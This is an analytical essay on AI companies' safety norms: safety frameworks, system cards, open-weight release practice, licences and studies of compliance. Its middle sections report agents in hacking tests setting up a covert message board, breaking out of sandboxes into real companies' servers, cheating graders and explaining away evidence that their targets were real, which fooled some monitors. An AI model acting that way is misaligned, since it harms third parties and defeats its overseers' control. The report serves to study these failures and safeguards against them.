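The standard is also loose. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two careful readers of the same Safeguards Report could disagree about whether they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in the newsletter ailabwatch, calls the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor but objects that it generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards. Without a specified level of confidence, it is hard to show that the company has broken its commitment.

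OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

### What a system card contains

Outsiders can see some of this evidence in the system card. Astra's card begins with a summary of the main risks and a short, very general description of the training data. It then reports how the model handled harmful requests, teenage users, jailbreaks, medical questions and tasks that might lead it to exceed its instructions. It also includes findings from outside testers and a long section on how easily people can monitor the model. Most results appear beside those of earlier models, so readers can see whether a problem is getting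 better or worse.

OpenAI's framework calls for the company to publish the scope of its tests, its findings on each dangerous ability and its reasons for releasing the model. For a model above the High threshold, OpenAI must also describe the safeguards. It may leave out details to protect trade secrets or safety.

A developer can change a card after the release. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September, 19 days after publication, because it had set up the test wrongly. It had already added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model would be reliable elsewhere. The corrections are a good sign, but anyone who chose the model from the original card had worse information.

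### Thresholds at three companies

OpenAI's framework tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Under the framework, a harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Many serious harms, such as most fraud, therefore fall outside it, and OpenAI handles them through other policies.

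Each ability has two thresholds. A model with *High* capability significantly increases an existing danger. In hacking, for example, it might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against severe harm before it releases such a model, and must protect the model from theft while developing it.

A model with *Critical* capability might find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. For such a model, OpenAI needs safeguards against severe harm during development too, because the model could do great damage from inside the company, whether it acts on its own or an employee or thief misuses it.

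METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contained all nine elements it looked for, including conditions for halting development. They differed more in their definitions of what is dangerous.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the thresholds | High and Critical capability | Capability Thresholds | Critical Capability Levels |
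| Weapons covered | Biological and chemical | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear |
| Other dangers covered | Hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking, autonomous AI research | Hacking, AI research, harmful manipulation, misalignment |
| First threshold for weapons | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat | Significant help for people with a basic technical background | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |

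In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR compared, a model reached the higher weapons threshold if it could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. Anthropic has since revised that framework. A model reaches OpenAI's higher threshold if it could enable an expert to create a new and highly dangerous threat, or could do the whole job itself.

For help with weapons, OpenAI compares a new model with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Under either baseline, a developer can't argue that its new model adds no danger because last year's model could do the same. OpenAI's clause about competitors allows a similar argument, but only under the conditions above.

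In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the rules in California and the EU. This framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which OpenAI's main framework does not track as separate categories.

### A break-in by a model nobody planned to release

Most of these checks take place before release because developers expected the danger to begin at release. In 2019, for example, OpenAI worried about what outsiders would do with GPT-2. A model that only writes text can do little harm until outsiders use it, but one that runs code and uses other software can do harm during a test.

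OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Many copies of the model worked on separate tasks as agents, each in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service called Artifactory to install software.

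In May, during training, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Agents began using the service as a message board, and one found a way to make it send requests to the internet on the agent's behalf. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

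The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing. The leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. By 8 July the agents had both the board and internet access again.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck began to look for answers elsewhere. One found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online, and others used flaws in the site to run their own code. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded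 four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the flag by cheating, but after reading about the test online, they concluded that the grader would also check their method, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the activity to its own models four days later.

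### Why the release rules did not cover the test

OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that protect its public products so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. This is a sensible way to run a test if the sandbox contains the models. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests.

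The framework also did not clearly cover safety tests, even though a test that runs a strong model thousands of times can be one of the most dangerous things a company does. It applied to frontier models that OpenAI planned to release and to internal agents that were a substantial advance in capability. For models with High hacking capability, it required safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment".

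Publicity has the same limit, because developers publish a system card when they release a model, and a model that stays inside the company may never get one. Customers can't report its mistakes, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Restricting internal work also slows research and uses computing power, so a company has an incentive to put off controls when outsiders can't tell that they are missing.

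OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring by studying this incident. Employees had seen warning signs for weeks, which is the more useful finding. Better software would have helped, but so would a rule about who had to be told about those signs and who could stop the test.

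### The other companies' incidents

Anthropic then searched its own records, and other companies also reported break-ins by models being tested. Someone had left the internet connection open for most of these models, so they did not need to escape.

| Developer | Model under test | What the model did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, and opened a database with several hundred rows of data |
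| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after recognising that it was real |
| Meta | A model that Meta did not name | Exploited a flaw in another company's service |
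| Google | Gemini | Found public information and guessed login details to enter three websites |

All five cases involved Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes one problem, which affected several customers, to an invented company name that matched a real web domain. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that a "misconfiguration" had let its model access the internet. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported that Google's tests took place in May, but the break-ins became public only in September.

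Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the company's first three cases on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion, and they might never have found out if the company had not looked. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in records it had missed. A search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

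Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation without internet access. By September, it had concluded that its models also tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

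The later explanation is more convincing because it is based on experiments as well as on what the model wrote about its beliefs. It also casts more doubt on pre-release testing, since Anthropic's earlier audits had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

OpenAI also reports that models went beyond the permitted targets 19 times in a test that AISI, a government body, began on 25 July. Two of these events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company's models caused the rest.

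### How a threshold changed the plan for Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after testing Astra, it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking capability. Its earlier models had reached only the High level. OpenAI was still investigating the Hugging Face break-in when the tests raised this concern, but Astra had played no part in the break-in.

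After the finding, OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, increased protection for the weights and began to monitor every use of the model with tools, such as software that lets it run code. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to act when a model has reached a Critical threshold or when OpenAI expects it to. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure, so it avoided spending weeks working with a model that might be dangerous while it looked for proof.

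The threshold explains only part of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for the slower pace. After the break-in, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

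The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, so a project that spends $1 million on running a model would need about $200,000 more. A company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to save that money by cutting the monitoring, which no customer sees.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

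OpenAI released Astra two days later, but its most advanced hacking functions went first to a small group of testers. Accounts that OpenAI considered risky got a version that refused more requests. Monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions, and could stop a task if it appeared to exceed its permissions. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

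Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of its hacking ability. Because OpenAI's staff had agreed on the framework before anyone had a launch date to protect, they already had a reason to stop work, which is the main advantage of setting thresholds early.

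But the release came only 27 days after the first announcement, and OpenAI was still working out some of the rules during that time. Its framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, yet on 18 August it was still promising a revision. OpenAI could reply that it named the new controls at once and paused whatever did not meet them, but it still wrote the standard, did the work and judged the result itself, all within a month.

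The outside tests were less reassuring than OpenAI's own. OpenAI planted tempting targets around some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, and Astra attacked none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in about 55% of runs. AISI simulated a hacking test in which someone seemed to have left the internet on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes inventing identities to get malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went out of bounds in 2 of 500.

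Nothing in AISI's test was real, and AISI could not yet tell whether Astra acted as it did because it recognised this. The results are still a good reason to have outsiders design some of the tests, since a developer that has just had one kind of accident naturally tests for that kind.

### New rules for work inside the company

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and only some had access at first.

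Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its earlier security work had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they execute, ends the task and alerts a person.

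Outside firms that test its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards must now agree to several rules. The sandbox should normally have no internet access, and testers should first have the model try to escape it under close supervision. They should check that every task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access, because a model wrongly told that it has no access has a reason to treat real systems as fake.

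Both companies also found that some of the trouble began in training. OpenAI had rewarded its research model for solutions it reached by tampering with its surroundings. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and it misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models did. Developers therefore have to check the training exercises as well as the finished model. Anthropic had found problems in more than 10% of its exercises during a month-long freeze in April, before the incidents came to light.

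Monitoring remains the weakest of the new safeguards. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but one set of monitors that reviews records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. In October, METR reported that outside testing had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it can do more without writing out its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. If later models continue this trend, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

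## Which norms apply when anyone can download the model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up monitoring, account bans and trusted access. It can't recall the model either, because anyone with a copy can upload it again.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened after Civitai, a website where people share modified image and video models, banned models designed to imitate real people. Civitai introduced the ban in May 2025 under pressure from new regulations and payment companies. Users saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

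Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs, such as the filter against sexual images that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anyone who had downloaded the model could switch the filter off by changing a line of code. Other safeguards are refusals trained into the model itself, and users can remove these by fine-tuning it. The norms for open-weight models therefore mostly concern what developers do before releasing them.

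### Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and the first licences

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion in August 2022 under a licence that allowed commercial use but prohibited certain purposes. Anyone who passed the model on had to impose the same restrictions. Within months, online communities were using it to make sexual images of people without their consent. DreamBooth, a technique released that September, let them adapt the model to a particular person using three to five photographs.

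OpenAI released a comparable image generator, DALL-E 2, four months before Stable Diffusion. The company kept the weights private and filtered both the training data and users' requests. People still got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used it on a large scale to target individuals.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, for non-commercial use, but someone posted them on the forum 4chan about a week later. That July, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. The licence banned a list of harmful uses. It also required companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which looks more like a measure against competitors than a safety rule. According to Fortune (2026), Meta used openness to set itself apart from rivals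 that sold access to closed models.

### What a developer can do before release

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the hardest safeguard to remove, because a user who wants the missing ability has to train it into the model. Stability AI's releases are close to an experiment on this. The company trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on loosely filtered web images, removed sexual images for version 2.0, and apparently let them back in for its next major model, SDXL, after users complained.

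Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants people had made of each model on Civitai and found 37,075 sexual ones based on version 1, 186 based on version 2, and 19,015 based on SDXL. The drop from version 1 to version 2 is more than 99%, but people also made far fewer non-sexual variants of version 2. For every 100 non-sexual variants, there were 49 sexual ones for version 1, 20 for version 2, and 69 for SDXL. So the filter probably worked, but its effect was smaller than the drop in totals. It may also have helped make version 2 unpopular, which gives a developer competing for users a reason not to filter.

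Filtering achieved less in a test on biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biological datasets when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction, though halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it.

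A developer can also offer the model through an API first and look for problems before publishing the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before that deadline. The two government institutes found that K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack systems. Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

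Such a delay is useful only if test results can change the decision to release. Z.ai announced its two-week delay for GLM-5.3 before it had finished testing the model's safeguards, and a company that has promised a date will find it awkward to cancel the release.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of open-weight models have often measured safety by the share of harmful requests the released version refuses. This is a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker, who will remove the refusals first. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could.

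OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equally good model from scratch. When they trained the model with rewards for complying with harmful requests, it refused almost none of them and kept its other abilities.

Next, they trained gpt-oss to answer biology questions while searching the web. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. To improve its hacking, they trained it on contests in which players break into a system to find a hidden code.

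The altered model still fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It roughly matched o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and was worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reached the same conclusion about gpt-oss.

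OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On SecureBio's tests, the altered model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. If anything, the comparison overstated the added risk, because OpenAI had not retrained its rivals' models to be dangerous.

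More developers should copy this test, but comparing a model only with those already available lets the danger grow in small steps, as when OpenAI released GPT-2 in increasingly large sizes. OpenAI's fixed threshold guards against this if the tests show the most the model can do. But most of the biology tests substituted harmless questions for weapons work, and attackers have years to find better training methods than OpenAI's.

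### Practice in the United States, China and Europe

The leading American companies generally publish weaker models than the ones they sell. Meta has changed its position several times. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that earlier in 2026 Meta declined to publish the weights of its Muse Spark model for safety reasons. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta had judged the remaining risks acceptable for use within its own assistant. These decisions are consistent because Meta can monitor and change its assistant.

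In August, Meta published a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark. Glimmer scores 35 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, compared with 57 for the latest version of Spark (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Glimmer*, 2026). American open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the White House's voluntary review of new frontier models (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026), so the developer's own tests may be the only ones before release.

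Chinese developers more often publish their best models. Moonshot and Z.ai do, and Alibaba has begun to release the largest versions of its Qwen models, which Brand and Lambert (2026) call a surprising turn in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, so the company can have been surprised only by how well the training worked.

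The French company Mistral is Europe's best-known open-weight developer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that Mistral had published a framework for moderating users' inputs but no further tests of dangerous capabilities, though it had reportedly committed to the EU's code of practice. Moderating inputs protects a hosted service but has no effect on a downloaded copy. They also found no common standard for deciding which advanced models are safe to publish, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

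### What the makers of video generators report

In December 2025, Kamachee and colleagues published a comparison of ten families of open-weight video generators, each with more than 10,000 downloads from Hugging Face in the previous month. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Genmo, Lightricks, NVIDIA, Stability AI, Tencent and Z.ai. The researchers searched technical reports and licences for five measures against sexual images of people who had not consented.

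| Measure | Families with a published mention | What the developers published |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material out of the training data | 1 of 10 | One sentence from Alibaba |
| Training the model to lose the ability or resist retraining | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
| Testing whether the model can produce sexual material | 1 of 10 | An account of NVIDIA's red teaming |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
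| Banning such images in the licence | 5 of 10 | From one sentence to two sections |

The researchers wrote to all the developers. Only the makers of Z.ai's CogVideoX replied, saying briefly that they had filtered the data and tested the model. None of the developers reported testing a model after hostile fine-tuning, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

A developer may have safeguards that it doesn't report, and the researchers read only English-language documents. A published claim may not mean much either. Alibaba wrote that it had filtered all the training data for its Wan models, yet Wan accounted for 62% of the sexual video models that the researchers found on Civitai and an archive of the site, and 41% of the others. (These searches covered sexual material in general, since nobody could tell from them who had consented.)

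The most common measure was a licence clause, which is also the cheapest for the developer.

### Who can enforce a licence?

A licence is an arrangement between the developer and the user, so normally only the developer can sue over a breach. A woman who finds her face in a fake sexual video generally can't rely on the model's licence, even if it bans what the user did. She needs a separate law, such as one against sharing intimate images without consent. The developer could sue, but it has little to gain, and it would first have to find out who made the video and with which model.

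Developers often cannot enforce their terms against people who download a model. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* showed 442,064 downloads in September 2026, and users did not need approval to download the model. A court might order a website to identify an account holder, but this won't help if the user gave a false name or got the file from someone else. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract law, and a contract may not bind someone who never accepted it.

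A developer may be unable to enforce its licence even when it knows who the user is. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this use, but the company would have had little chance of enforcing the ban against a foreign army.

Some newer licences focus on large businesses, especially those that host a model and sell access to it. A host is much easier to find than a private user because it has to advertise the model to customers. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) compares Moonshot's last two licences, and Brand and Lambert quote the new clause in Z.ai's licence.

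| Model | Who faces the extra condition | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosts with over $20 million in yearly revenue | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hosts with over $10 billion in yearly revenue | Pass a security review by Z.ai |

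Under Z.ai's licence, a cloud company with revenue of $15 billion must pass the review before it sells access to GLM-5.3. The licence exempts finished products built on the model, such as coding assistants, from this review, as noze's *GLM-5.3* explains. A host with revenue of $2 billion can sell access without a review. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash comes under the standard MIT licence, which requires no review.

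The review is poorly targeted as a safety rule because it covers the largest cloud companies, which usually have staff who look for abuse, but exempts a small host that promises never to look at its customers' requests. The licence lets Z.ai decide the scope and method of the review, and Z.ai could also use the review to choose which large competitors may sell its model. Moonshot's purpose seems more plainly commercial. Interconnected calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

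Still, hosts are a sensible target for rules. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and few people own machines that can run it at full size. If a licence required every host to watch for attacks, the developer would recover some of the oversight it gave up, though not over users with their own hardware. Khawam (2026) argues similarly in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that government controls can still work after publication if applied at the right chokepoints.

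American companies are dropping their restrictions. Google and Meta have switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not limit what people use the model for. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, contrasts this with Llama's commercial restrictions in Saini (2026), *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*. Meta has given up its list of forbidden uses for Muse Glimmer, but it could rarely have enforced such a list.

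### Openness and the evidence of added risk

Open weights benefit defenders as well as interpretability researchers, because defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse them. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

NVIDIA, Palantir, Meta and other companies also made an economic case for open models in a July 2026 letter, which said that "premature restrictions" could stifle competition or drive innovation abroad. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, adds the common arguments that such models cost less and let users keep their data on their own servers. The signatories have their own interests. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips to people who run these models.

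Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objects to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power". Published weights give users some independence, but most users can't afford to train the next model, so they still depend on a few developers to keep publishing. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, describes a similar dispute over whether openness helps other firms catch up or mainly makes powerful companies look responsible. He expects some benefits to spread because those companies are competing hard for technological leadership. Nobody has measured these benefits well, so Özcan and colleagues had to infer them largely from studies of open science and ordinary open-source software.

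The evidence of harm is strongest for sexual images, where researchers can trace many of the tools to a few open-weight models. Closed models can cause the same harm if their safeguards are poor. In late December 2025, users of xAI's Grok made as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, xAI could change Grok for everyone afterwards.

The evidence on hacking is more mixed. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of the 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20. K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, but nobody was defending that network.

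In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the K3 results as a sign that the alarm may be exaggerated. But the K3 results offer little reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same exploit-writing test in Z.ai's own trials, compared with 32.2% for K3.

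The evidence is weakest on how much harm an open release adds. An attacker might have done the same harm with an older open-weight model or a jailbroken closed one, and victims rarely learn which model the attacker used. For biological weapons, the gpt-oss study measured a model's knowledge and reasoning, which does not show that the model would help a real attacker succeed.

Özcan and colleagues rightly warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as proof of safety, though it isn't proof of danger either. But a developer can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it, while it can still publish a safe one it held back. This is a good reason to withhold the weights of a model that may be near a dangerous threshold, but a poor reason to restrict the many small models that are nowhere near it.

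## Do companies keep to their own norms?

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a system card, but hardly anyone outside the company can check how well it guards its weights or whether its staff ran the tests the card describes. Most studies of whether companies keep their promises therefore grade what the companies publish, so a company that describes its precautions well can outscore one that takes better precautions but doesn't disclose them.

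### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. They said they would test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and audio, publish what their models can and can't do, study social risks, and work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The government set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

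In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

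Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling images and audio, but companies that made neither could get full marks. The eight companies that made images or audio averaged 84%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had never agreed to publish most of this evidence, and they have a good reason not to describe their security in detail. A point doesn't prove that a promise changed what a company did, because the company may have done the same thing before it promised anything. The study is better evidence that the promises were hard to check than that companies ignored them.

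### The Seoul promises of 2024

The promise companies made at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the signatories had to publish their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

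The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, found just after the deadline that most of the sixteen original signatories had not met every part of the promise. According to METR's list, six signatories had no framework. IBM and Samsung were not among the six, although IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight of the twenty eventual signatories as having no framework.

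SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, then examined what the twelve frameworks commit companies to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54%. None of the twelve frameworks committed a company to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and most used phrases like "may consider" in their passages on pausing development.

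The researchers chose a demanding standard, so the low scores are less damning than they look. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores cover only the frameworks' text. Companies outside the leading five wrote the best passage on 16 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because they face less pressure to act on what they write.

A company can also follow its framework exactly without making a model any safer. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that a policy is unreliable if it lets the chief executive override safety recommendations, as OpenAI's does.

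### Grades for transparency and safety

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models on the economy. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Meta's score fell 29 points, OpenAI's 14 and Anthropic's 5.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote many of the questions, added companies such as xAI and Alibaba, and compiled the evidence themselves for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted its own report. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

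IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures openness, so a company could get full marks by disclosing everything about a dangerous model.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) comes closer to judging conduct because its evidence includes safety test results as well as policies. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ on preventing catastrophes such as loss of human control over AI.

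These grades depend heavily on who awards them. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and several reviewers share its concerns. Each reviewer also decided how to weight the indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Three of the four failed, so some of the low grades may partly reflect the missing answers. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

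### Late and missing documents

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, to users on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. The card came out in mid-April, and outside experts found that the first version lacked detail. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, and the company replied that it was keeping its commitments.

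OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get a system card.

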